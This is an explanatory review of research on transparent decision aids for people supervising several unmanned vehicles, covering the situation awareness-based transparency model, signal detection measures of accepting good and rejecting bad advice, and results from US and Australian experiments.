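# Transparency in Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles: Decision Aids, Manual Verification and Trust

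## What does the operator of several unmanned vehicles do, and what makes a decision aid transparent?

An unmanned vehicle, which many sources call an uninhabited vehicle, is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with no person aboard. Running one has often taken several people. Armed forces would like one person to run several, which is possible only if software takes over most of the work, including some of the judgement about which vehicle should do what. A decision aid is software that recommends an action and leaves a person free to accept or reject it. Its transparency is the display content that shows what the aid intends, why it recommends an action and what it expects to happen as a result.

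### From steering one vehicle to supervising several

In a search for a missing man near a military base, one operator might supervise two drones, a ground vehicle and a patrol boat, all uncrewed. A witness saw the man by the shore, and fog is coming in. Software keeps the drones in the air and moves each vehicle along its route, so the operator does not steer any of them. A decision aid proposes sending one of the drones and lists the boat as the alternative. The operator checks the proposal against the commander's instructions and any reports the aid has not received, then sends the drone or overrules the aid.

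Operating several unmanned vehicles is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while automation handles the moment-to-moment control. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain the division of labour with nested control loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next one navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload, such as sensors. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. A person who flies one aircraft by hand has little attention left for the mission, let alone for three more aircraft, so the innermost loop must be automated. Decision aids like the one in the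 search example work in the outermost loop, where most of the human judgement remains.

Systems also differ in how much authority the operator keeps. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale runs from level 1, where the computer offers no assistance, to level 10, where it ignores the human. For vehicle control, the important boundary is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, which engineers call management by consent. At level 6 it acts by itself unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, which is management by exception. People often describe an operator who must approve each action as "in the loop" and one who watches and may intervene as "on the loop", but the usage is loose. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, applies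 "on the loop" to supervisory control in general.

An action the operator overlooks is delayed if it needs approval, but goes ahead if the operator can only veto it. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 participants each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, with one of four grades of automation. At the highest grade, the software armed and fired weapons on its own after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to object. Participants in that group scored highest on questions about the current situation, yet they destroyed more wrong targets than participants with the two middle grades. Each grade had only three participants and the difference in wrong targets was not statistically significant, so it is only suggestive. Requiring approval does not guarantee scrutiny either, since an operator can approve without looking.

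Much of the research on transparency uses the consent arrangement, in which the operator accepts the aid's Plan A or chooses Plan B. In other experiments, the operator only watches. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, asked 45 students to monitor a display of a small ground vehicle moving along a set path and to answer questions about what it was doing. The students had no advice to accept or reject, so a study like this can measure understanding and trust but not how often people make bad decisions about advice.

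### Misuse and disuse

No decision aid is always right, and operators can rely on one too much or too little. These errors are usually called misuse and disuse, after Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make decisions biased in its favour. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because it gives too many false alarms. In experiments with decision aids, the terms have a narrower meaning. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice.

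Both errors have occurred outside the laboratory. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mills where some operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Better automation may worsen the first error. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

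Operators can reduce both misuse (accepting wrong advice) and disuse (rejecting right advice) only by getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Telling them to trust the aid less and be more careful can increase their total errors. Suppose that an aid makes 100 recommendations and 75 are right. An operator who accepts all of them makes 25 errors, all of them misuse. If the operator becomes wary and rejects one recommendation in five, with no idea which ones are wrong, they will on average reject 15 good recommendations and still accept 20 bad ones. Misuse falls by five cases but disuse rises by 15, for a total of 35 errors.

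Transparency is supposed to give the operator that ability. The argument depends on trust, which Lee and See treat as an attitude, the expectation that automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust, but an operator who trusts the automation may still lack the time to engage it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little to disuse.

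An operator who can see the reasons for a recommendation should be able to adjust trust case by case. In the search for the missing man, the aid might skip the nearest vehicle and propose one farther away. An operator who sees only the proposal may think it is a mistake and overrule it. If the display also shows that the nearest vehicle lacks a suitable sensor, the operator has a reason to accept, which prevents disuse of the aid. The aid might also recommend a drone based on a weather report that is hours old. Showing the report's age prevents misuse by giving the operator a reason to refuse.

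The argument's weak point is its assumption that the operator reads and judges the reasons, rather than merely finding a recommendation more persuasive because it comes with reasons. Experiments can test whether people do this. Legal requirements for human oversight depend on much the same assumption.

### The three-level model

Most designers of transparent displays for unmanned vehicles start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). An "agent" in this literature is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence, so a decision aid counts as one. Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well the interface lets an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

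The model's structure comes from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which divides a person's grasp of a changing environment into perceiving its elements, comprehending what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these into three kinds of information about the agent. They also drew on a standard description of software agents as having beliefs, desires and intentions, and on Lee's earlier argument that operators should be able to see an automated system's purpose, process and performance.

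Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. A typical map display shows a vehicle's proposed route as a dashed line that becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan. In the search example, level 1 would include only the choice of drone and its path to the shore, not the reasons for either.

Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the plan, including the constraints that shaped it. Chen and colleagues borrow a design from Kilgore and Voshell in which the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it can reach the target and the icon's opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. An operator can see at a glance that a vehicle with a large, faint icon would arrive quickly but is poorly equipped for the task.

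Level 3 covers the projected outcome, including what the agent expects to follow, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain these projections are. A display can show the uncertainty as a margin around the projected path that widens as the uncertainty grows, or state it in a plain sentence. Bhaskara quotes an example from an early experiment by Mercado and colleagues: "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

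There was some reason to include uncertainty in the model. Cummings and Mitchell tested four levels of automation, one of which highlighted periods when the operator would probably have too much to do. Its predictions for the next five minutes were highly likely to come true, and those for ten to fifteen minutes ahead were much less likely to, but the display did not show this difference. Under heavy workload, the operators treated all the predictions as equally probable, and this group performed worst. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the poor performance mainly to the operators' excessive requests to delay their deadlines, and they name the prominence of the predictions as a likely related cause.

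Chen and colleagues did not intend each level to depend on the ones below it. They suggest that under time pressure an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, levels 1 and 3. A later paper from the same line of work, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes the levels as independent and extends the model so that information also flows from the human to the agent. Experimenters have nonetheless tended to add the levels cumulatively, comparing level 1 with levels 1 and 2, and then with all three. This design can show what projections add to reasoning, but not what effect they would have without it.

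The levels also overlap more than their numbering suggests. Chen and colleagues list the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. Studies also differ in where they place the importance that an aid gives to each vehicle capability. A display by Stowers and colleagues introduced it at medium transparency, along with the agent's reasoning, whereas *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a later experiment that drew on consultation with Australian Defence, includes it in the low-transparency condition. "High transparency" may therefore refer to different displays in different studies, so comparing their results requires first checking what each display showed.

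The main alternative is older by a year. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, complained that researchers had confined the idea to reliability figures, explanations of odd behaviour and accounts of a system's analytic workings. He proposed a wider list of what a robot should convey to a human:

- an intentional model, meaning why the robot exists and how it will generally behave;
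- a task model, with its current goals, progress, capabilities and errors;
- an analytical model of how it reaches decisions;
- an environment model of the terrain, weather and threats around it.

Lyons calls this robot-to-human transparency. He adds robot-of-human transparency, which covers the division of labour and the human's own state, such as fatigue. His scheme includes information given before, during and after use, and he expects training to provide some of it. For example, an operator who has learned that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors can take more manual control on hearing that someone has compromised the sensors. The SAT model is narrower and easier to turn into a display, which may be why experimenters use it more often. Of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, which covers work up to January 2021, eight used the SAT model and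 one used Lyons's.

### What transparency is not

The word "transparent" can mislead because it has two meanings. Engineers who build remote-controlled robots sometimes call a system transparent when the operator forgets it is there and feels present at the remote site. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this "seeing-through" and contrast it with "seeing-into", where the display shows how the automation works. Research on decision aids uses the second meaning.

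Reliability is the share of trials on which the aid is right. It is a property of the aid rather than the display, so it can be high or low at any level of transparency. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* treats the two as separate factors, combining two levels of transparency with two of reliability. If the display shows a figure for the aid's reliability, however, Chen and colleagues count that information under level 3.

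A confidence score rates how likely a recommendation is to be correct. It may help the operator decide when to be suspicious, but it does not show which fact or calculation to suspect. Confidence information and transparency unavoidably overlap in part, because the SAT model of transparency already includes uncertainty. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment that varied the two separately. Some participants saw confidence information and others did not, and all of them used both a low-transparency and a high-transparency display.

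*Adaptable Automation Transparency* quotes the US National Academies, which define transparency as "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system". An explanation given after a decision comes too late to help with it, but can still affect the next one. Lyons describes a 2003 study of an aid for spotting targets in woodland, in which people's trust recovered faster after errors if they had information about why the aid failed. Lyons would count that information as transparency, but the National Academies' definition excludes it.

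### How to tell whether it works

Four outcomes matter in judging whether a transparent display helps. The first is accuracy, which must be measured separately as how often operators accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because a single total can hide a fall in one type of error and a rise in the other.

Extra information could lengthen or shorten decision time. Chen and colleagues expected it to increase the operator's workload, since there is more to read, but they also thought that a display that does some of the calculation could offset part of the added workload.

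In manual verification, the operator checks a recommendation against the raw information, for instance by working out independently which vehicle would arrive first. A drop in checking is hard to interpret by itself, because the display may have made the check unnecessary or the operator may have stopped being careful.

The last outcome is trust. A higher trust score is not necessarily better, because an operator who can see that an aid is unreliable should trust it less. Chen and colleagues stated that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency".

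## How do the experiments test transparency?

An experiment on advice needs a task in which every recommendation is clearly right or wrong and the operator has the information to check it. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia designed such a task, and experiments published since 2021 have used versions of it.

### The vehicle-selection task

In each trial, or mission, the participant sends one of two unmanned vehicles to a search area. A map shows the area, the vehicles and the route each would take. The vehicles may be aerial (UAV), ground (UGV) or surface (USV). A short text gives the mission's purpose for realism, but it doesn't affect the correct choice.

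Each vehicle has a score on three capabilities: how long it would take to arrive, how easily third parties could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Lower scores are better. Each capability has an importance weight that changes from mission to mission. The better vehicle has the lower scores on capabilities that make up more of the total weight. If the weights are 80, 10 and 10%, the participant only has to compare the vehicles on the first capability. If they are 45, 45 and 10%, no single capability outweighs the other two, so the participant has to compare the vehicles on at least two. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 60% of the missions required comparisons on more than one capability.

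Environmental factors, such as rain or traffic, can change the scores. Four of them appear on the map as yellow symbols, each with a letter for the capability it affects, a plus or minus sign and a number for the size of the effect. Only factors on a vehicle's route count. A separate window lists all four in words.

The decision aid, which participants know as the Recommender, makes the same calculation. It presents its choice as Plan A and the other vehicle as Plan B. It goes wrong when it leaves out a factor that lies on a route or miscalculates the size of the factor's effect. The participant chooses a plan within a time limit of 12 to 60 seconds, depending on the experiment. The screen then shows whether the aid and the participant were right.

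Most participants are university students with no experience of the work. They watch a training video and complete 20 missions without the aid, so they know how to do the calculation themselves. A session lasts two hours or more and includes 120 to 200 missions after the training. Participants who perform well earn a small cash bonus.

### One mission on three displays

The scores for an invented mission show what each level of transparency adds.

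| Capability | Weight | UAV 1 | UGV 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 20, or 34 with rain | 26 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 30 | 36 |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 40 | 25 |

Rain on UAV 1's route adds 14 to its time. With the rain included, UGV 2 is better on time and fuel (55% of the weight together), and UAV 1 is better only on discoverability (45%). The aid leaves out the rain, so it rates UAV 1 better on time and discoverability (90% together) and recommends it as Plan A. The participant should choose Plan B.

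With low transparency, as in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the display adds only a table in which more important capabilities have taller rows. The participant can see that the aid gives time and discoverability equal importance, which is correct and so offers no clue to the error. To find the error, the participant has to notice the rain on the map, add 14 to 20, compare 34 with 26 and work out which vehicle now has more of the weight.

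The medium-transparency display in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also labels each vehicle "Better" or "Poorer" on each capability and shows the aid's final scores as bars. Here it would label UAV 1 "Better" on time and give it a bar of 20. A participant who has noticed the rain can see that 20 is the score from the map, with nothing added for the rain. A miscalculation would be harder to spot. If the aid had added 4 for the rain instead of 14, the bar would show 24, and the participant would have to do the sum to find the error.

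High transparency shows how the aid calculated each score. Symbols above each bar show every factor the aid included and the amount it added or subtracted, and a green border marks the vehicle the aid rates better on that capability. In the invented mission, UAV 1's time bar would have no rain symbol above it. The participant could find this omission without any arithmetic by comparing the symbols on the route with those above the bars. If the aid had added 4 instead of 14, the participant could see that the two numbers differ.

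The aid can make an error and still recommend the right vehicle, because some errors are too small to change which vehicle is best. If the aid had added 10 for the rain, UAV 1's time would be 30, still worse than UGV 2's 26, and the aid would correctly recommend UGV 2. The experimenters include missions like this so that participants cannot simply reject the advice whenever they see a mistake. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, such missions were 10% of those with correct advice.

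Even the high-transparency display does not flag its own errors, so the participant has to look back at the map to notice that a symbol is missing. Someone who looks only at the graph sees a green border around the wrong vehicle's time bar, which may make the bad recommendation more convincing. The display can therefore make advice easier to check but also more persuasive when unchecked, and the experiments have to measure which effect is stronger.

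The names of the conditions can make the differences between displays seem larger or smaller than they are. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* includes a condition with no additional information, in which participants still see the weights as percentages. That display differs from the low-transparency display in other experiments mainly because it lacks the taller rows. Moving from low to high transparency adds the labels, the final scores and the workings together, so comparing the two cannot show which addition caused a change in performance. Comparing medium with high comes closer to isolating the effect of the workings.

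### Accuracy, sensitivity and response bias

The basic measures of accuracy are the hit rate, the share of correct recommendations that participants accept, and the correct rejection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that they reject. A display that makes people accept more recommendations, whether correct or wrong, raises the hit rate and lowers the correct rejection rate. Most of the experiments use signal detection theory to separate better judgement from greater willingness to accept.

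The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of how sound it is. Correct advice tends to leave a better impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The operator accepts if the impression is good enough to pass a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong advice leave, and response bias (c) describes where the threshold lies. The formulas use the false acceptance rate, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate:

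d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. An operator who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the operator tends to accept advice.

Suppose an operator uses two displays, A and B, with these invented results:

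| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | False acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .88 | .70 | .30 | 1.70 | −0.33 |
| B | .92 | .66 | .34 | 1.82 | −0.50 |

For display A, z(.88) is 1.175 and z(.30) is −0.524, so d′, their difference, is 1.70, and the criterion c, minus half their sum, is −0.33. The operator's d′ is higher with display B, which means the operator is better at telling good advice from bad, but the operator also accepts more of the bad advice with that display.

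If an operator receives 200 recommendations with each display, and 150 of them are right, the operator rejects 18 good recommendations and accepts 15 bad ones with display A. With display B, the operator rejects 12 good ones and accepts 17 bad ones. Total errors fall from 33 to 29, but misuse, or accepting bad recommendations, rises by two. Display A is still better, despite its lower d′, if accepting a bad recommendation does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

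A negative c can be appropriate. When three in four recommendations are right, an operator who cannot decide should usually accept. If d′ is 1.70 and both kinds of error are equally serious, a c of about −0.65 produces the fewest errors, which is further towards acceptance than in either invented case. A shift towards accepting advice is therefore evidence of overreliance only if the operator accepts more often than the aid's reliability and the seriousness of each kind of error justify.

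The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The researchers replace 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials behind the rate. For example, an operator who rejects all 25 wrong recommendations gets a false acceptance rate of .02 instead of 0.

Correct rejection rates are also less precise than hit rates, because participants have few chances to reject bad advice when the aid is usually right. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants completed 50 missions with each display, and the aid was wrong on 20% of them. One decision therefore changed a participant's correct rejection rate by 10 percentage points, but their hit rate by only 2.5. Averaging over many participants reduces this noise, but correct rejection rates remain less precise, so an experiment could miss a real change in them that it would have detected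 in hit rates.

The definition of a hit varies between experiments. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants scored a hit only if they correctly chose Plan A and correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate. A participant who sent the right vehicle but overlooked a harmless miscalculation did not score a hit. This stricter measure captures some understanding as well as choice, so a lower hit rate in that experiment does not always mean that people rejected good advice.

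### Time, workload and trust

Decision time is the number of seconds a participant takes to choose a vehicle, averaged over correct decisions only. Excluding errors prevents hasty acceptance of bad advice from making a display look efficient, but the averages then cannot show whether people rushed the decisions they got wrong.

Participants rate their own workload, usually on one of two scales. On the NASA Task Load Index, they rate six subscales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. They then pick, from each of the 15 possible pairs of subscales, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a subscale becomes its weight. The final score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15.

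The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique is a simpler measure in which participants have five seconds after each mission to rate their workload from 1 to 10. This gives a rating for each mission, whereas the NASA index relies on participants' memory of a whole block. The two scales differ in range and timing, so their raw scores are not comparable.

The researchers measure trust with a questionnaire that participants fill in after a block of missions or at the end of the experiment. Participants rate six statements, such as "I trust the Recommender", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their trust score is the average. A ten-item questionnaire measures how usable the system seems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

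A trust score for a whole block cannot show whether trust changed from one recommendation to the next. An experiment that varies the aid's reliability can at least test whether people trust the more reliable aid more. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants also rated their confidence in their own choice after each mission, which is different from trust in the aid.

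### Ways of observing manual verification

Experimenters can't record the checks people make in their heads. The most direct measure of checking so far comes from *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021). Participants could verify the aid's advice with a calculator but lost money when they used it, so each use was a deliberate check that they thought was worth the charge. The charge probably discouraged some checks, and the measure misses any that people made by eye or mental arithmetic.

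Other experiments ask participants whether the aid's information is accurate. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants made this judgement as part of their decision, so a participant who found a harmless error would select "Info Inaccurate Plan A". In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, participants made it after their decision and had three seconds to press "Accurate" or "Inaccurate".

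A correct answer suggests that the participant examined the figures, but does not prove it. When the information is accurate on 90% of missions, someone who always answers "accurate" is right 90% of the time. Asking the question on every mission may also encourage people to check more than they otherwise would.

Another sign is whether participants ask for more detail. In the second experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants began one block of missions with the low-transparency display and could click a button to see the high-transparency version. The paper also describes earlier work in which some participants asked for information as they needed it and others stepped through all of it in a fixed order. A click shows that someone wanted the extra information, but not that they compared it with the map.

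Eye tracking could record where participants look and for how long. A cheaper alternative is to cover parts of the display until the participant chooses to uncover them. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* and *Deciphering Automation Transparency* both recommend these methods for future research, but neither used them. These methods would not show whether participants understood what they saw.

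### The main experiments

Most of the experiments combine transparency with another condition that might change how people use advice. Loft and colleagues varied decision risk by deducting more of the participant's bonus for errors on some missions. The first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* used the same method, marking each mission as low or high risk, and gave participants six seconds to look over the mission before the advice appeared.

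In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, some participants saw whether the aid was "highly" confident, which they learned meant 90%, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60%. The aid's actual accuracy matched these rates, as it was right on 45 of every 50 high-confidence missions and 30 of every 50 lower-confidence ones.

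*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback on trust by showing participants a message to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* removed the recommendation in half the missions to test whether the extra information was useful without it.

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compares people who differ in attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* uses the same three levels of information, and its researchers also measured attention control but did not report the results there. The two papers may share participants, so they may not be independent evidence.

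In the table, a dash means that the paper's abstract gives no figure.

| Experiment | Year | Participants | Reliability of the aid | Transparency levels | Other factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loft and colleagues | 2021 | – | – | Two levels | Decision risk |
| *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* | 2023 | 193 | 65% or 90% | Medium, high | Reliability |
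| Tatasciore and Loft | 2024 | – | – | Low, high | Time limit |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 2024 | 131 | 75% | Low, high | Confidence information |
| *Deciphering Automation Transparency* | 2025 | 142 | 82.5% | None, medium, high | Recommendation present or absent |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Experiment 1 | 2025 | 73 | 80% | Low, high, participant's choice | Decision risk |
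| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Experiment 2 | 2025 | 88 | 80% | Low, high, participant's choice | None |
| *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* | 2025 | – | – | Low, high | Feedback on trust |
| *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* | 2025 | – | – | None, medium, high | Attention control |

The papers use two definitions of reliability. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* counts the aid as reliable on a mission only if both its information and its recommendation are correct. The other papers count every correct recommendation, even if there is a harmless error in the workings. By the stricter definition, the 75% reliability in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* would be 67.5%, close to the low-reliability condition in the 2023 experiment.

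The experiments also differ in whether each participant uses one display or both. Every participant in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* used both, so differences in ability between people could not distort the comparison. But people improve with practice, so the researchers had to vary which display came first. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, each participant used only one display, which avoids carry-over from one display to the other but requires more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

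### The US base-defence task

The Australian experiments followed work by US Army researchers that used a different simulation. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants act as an operator who completed missions by giving orders to a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. A later experiment by Stowers and colleagues, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a base-defence task in which an agent helped manage the vehicles and served as a decision aid. As in the Australian task, participants accepted the recommended plan or chose an alternative, and the researchers compared three levels of transparency.

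The high-transparency displays differ in content and form. Those in the US experiments included statements about what the agent was uncertain of, while the Australian display gives the effect of each factor as a single number with no margin of uncertainty. The Australian display also uses symbols and bars, whereas earlier experiments on vehicle management typically explained the agent's reasoning in text, which takes longer to read. Results could therefore differ between the two tasks because of the wording or layout of the display as much as the amount of reasoning it shows.

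## Does transparency help operators tell good advice from bad?

In most of the experiments, transparency helped operators tell good advice from bad, though usually modestly. Operators improved mainly by accepting more of the good advice. Two US experiments from 2016 suggest that transparency can also help operators reject bad advice, but the later Australian experiments have not reproduced that result.

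### The US experiments

In 2016, Mercado and colleagues gave each participant three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block. For every mission, an agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B. In each block, three of the eight recommendations were wrong because of outside information available to the participants, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants received four messages before each mission, two of them relevant, and could catch an error by comparing the plan with the messages.

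The low-transparency display gave only the basic plan, such as which vehicle would search which sector. Medium transparency added the agent's reasons in a text box and in a graphic with a coloured wedge for each factor, such as speed or coverage. High transparency also showed the agent's uncertainties by making the relevant wedges and vehicle icons see-through and stating them in a sentence.

Transparency helped operators both accept good advice (hits) and reject bad advice (correct rejections). According to Bhaskara's 2017 review, showing the decision aid's reasons raised the hit rate by 11 percentage points to 87% and the correct rejection rate by 12 points to 67%. Also showing the aid's uncertainty made no significant difference to the hit rate, which reached 89%, but it raised the correct rejection rate by another 14 points to 81%.

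A rough calculation from these averages gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8 with the basic plan, 1.6 with the reasons and 2.1 with the uncertainty. Response bias (c) was about −0.3 with the basic plan and with the reasons, and −0.2 with the uncertainty. These figures suggest that the reasons helped participants judge the advice better without making them more inclined to accept it, and that the uncertainty made them slightly less inclined to accept it.

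However, each participant's correct rejection rate in a block was based on three wrong recommendations, so it could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

In another US experiment from 2016, Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while an agent recommended changes of route. Bhaskara reports that participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but refused good recommendations about equally often with or without one. When the display also gave the age of the fog report, participants accepted more wrong recommendations than they did with the reason alone. Wright and colleagues thought this detail created ambiguity. Participants had to judge for themselves whether, for example, an hour-old report was still true.

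Stowers and colleagues, in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), studied the effects of showing operators more than an agent's reasoning. An early report of their work, reviewed by Bhaskara, describes three displays. The least transparent explained the agent's reasoning. The second added projections, such as which vehicle would arrive first, and the third added the agent's uncertainties and the assumptions it made to fill those gaps. In one mission, for example, the length of a search was uncertain, and the agent assumed it would be short.

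Hit rates were lowest with reasons alone and highest with all three kinds of information. The early report included neither the statistical significance of this difference nor any correct rejection rates. The results are therefore some evidence that information about projections and uncertainty helps people accept good advice, but they do not show whether it helps people reject bad advice.

### A contrary result

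Bhaskara and colleagues published the experiment *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* in 2021. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency increased participants' bias towards agreeing with the aid, lowered their correct rejection rate and reduced their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good advice from bad.

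Reviewers may disagree about this experiment. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a study in which transparency improved the accuracy of decisions made with an aid called "the Recommender". The Australian researchers use the same name for their aid, so this is probably the same study. Both descriptions could be correct if one addition to the display improved accuracy and another reduced it. Even so, the drop in accuracy shows that extra information can do harm, and any explanation of how transparency works has to account for that.

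### Could the displays explain the conflict?

One possible explanation is that the aids failed in different ways. Bhaskara points out that everything on the display in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The agent had reasoned correctly from incomplete information. A participant who saw the agent's reasons could compare them with the messages and notice what it had not taken into account.

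In the Australian vehicle-selection task, the errors are in the aid's calculations, so the transparent display repeats them, as in the invented mission with the overlooked rain. An operator who does not compare the display with the map could easily become more confident in the bad advice.

The type of information may also matter. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the largest gain in correct rejections came from statements of uncertainty, which show the operator where to look for a problem. The Australian displays contain no such statements. Operators may be more likely to question a plan when they see its uncertainties than when they see a finished calculation. But uncertainty information doesn't simply make people more suspicious, since the early report from Stowers and colleagues found the highest hit rate when the display included it. In the convoy experiment, participants accepted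 more bad advice when they were given the age of the fog report, even though it was a reason for doubt.

The starting points also differed. With the basic plan, participants in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues rejected only about 55% of wrong recommendations. With the low-transparency display in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants already rejected 72%, perhaps because they had learned to do the whole calculation by hand. Giving reasons for the advice may help most when people would otherwise have little idea how to judge it.

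These differences could explain why the US result differs from the Australian experiments in which correct rejections stayed level, but they do not fully explain why correct rejections fell in 2021. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* does not trace that fall to any particular part of the display. Testing the explanation would require an experiment that kept the same display and varied only the source of the aid's errors, so that the aid sometimes lacked outside information and sometimes miscalculated.

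### Hit rates rise and correct rejections stay level

The Australian experiments since 2023 have mostly found that high transparency raises hit rates but changes correct rejections little. It improved sensitivity in two of them, one that added a second task and one that varied the time limit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that both gains came more from hits than from correct rejections, and that participants in both experiments became more inclined to agree with the aid.

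The table gives the rates from other experiments. "No clear change" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Experiment | Change in the display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Basic plan to reasons | 76% to 87% | 55% to 67% |
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasons to reasons and uncertainty | 87% to 89% (no clear change) | 67% to 81% |
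| *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* | Medium to high | 88% to 94% | No clear change |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Low to high | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73% (no clear change) |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Experiment 1 | Low to high | 88% to 92% | No clear change |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Experiment 2 | Low to high | Higher | No clear change |

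The increase from 88% to 94% is not directly comparable with the others because that experiment used the stricter definition of a hit, so part of the six-point increase may reflect a better understanding of the information rather than fewer refusals of good advice.

Correct rejections leveled off even though there was room to improve. With high transparency, participants in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* accepted 91% of the good recommendations but rejected only 73% of the bad ones.

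An experiment of this size could miss a gain of two or three points in correct rejections because participants' correct rejection rates varied so much. Their standard deviation was about 20 points, compared with about 8 for hit rates. The experiment would probably detect a gain as large as the 12 or 14 points in the US experiment.

### Six experiments combined

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore and colleagues pooled two new experiments with four of their group's earlier ones, which had compared low and high transparency in the same task or a very similar one. High transparency had produced no significant overall gain in sensitivity in the two new experiments, and they wanted to know how this fitted with their earlier results.

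For each outcome, the analysis takes the difference between the two displays in each experiment and averages the differences. More precise experiments count for more. The researchers used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect of transparency varies from one experiment to another, for example because the missions or time limits differ. In the standard version, the weight of an experiment is

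w = 1/(v + τ²)

where v is the variance of that experiment's estimate, which is smaller when the estimate is more precise, and τ² is the variance of the true effects across experiments.

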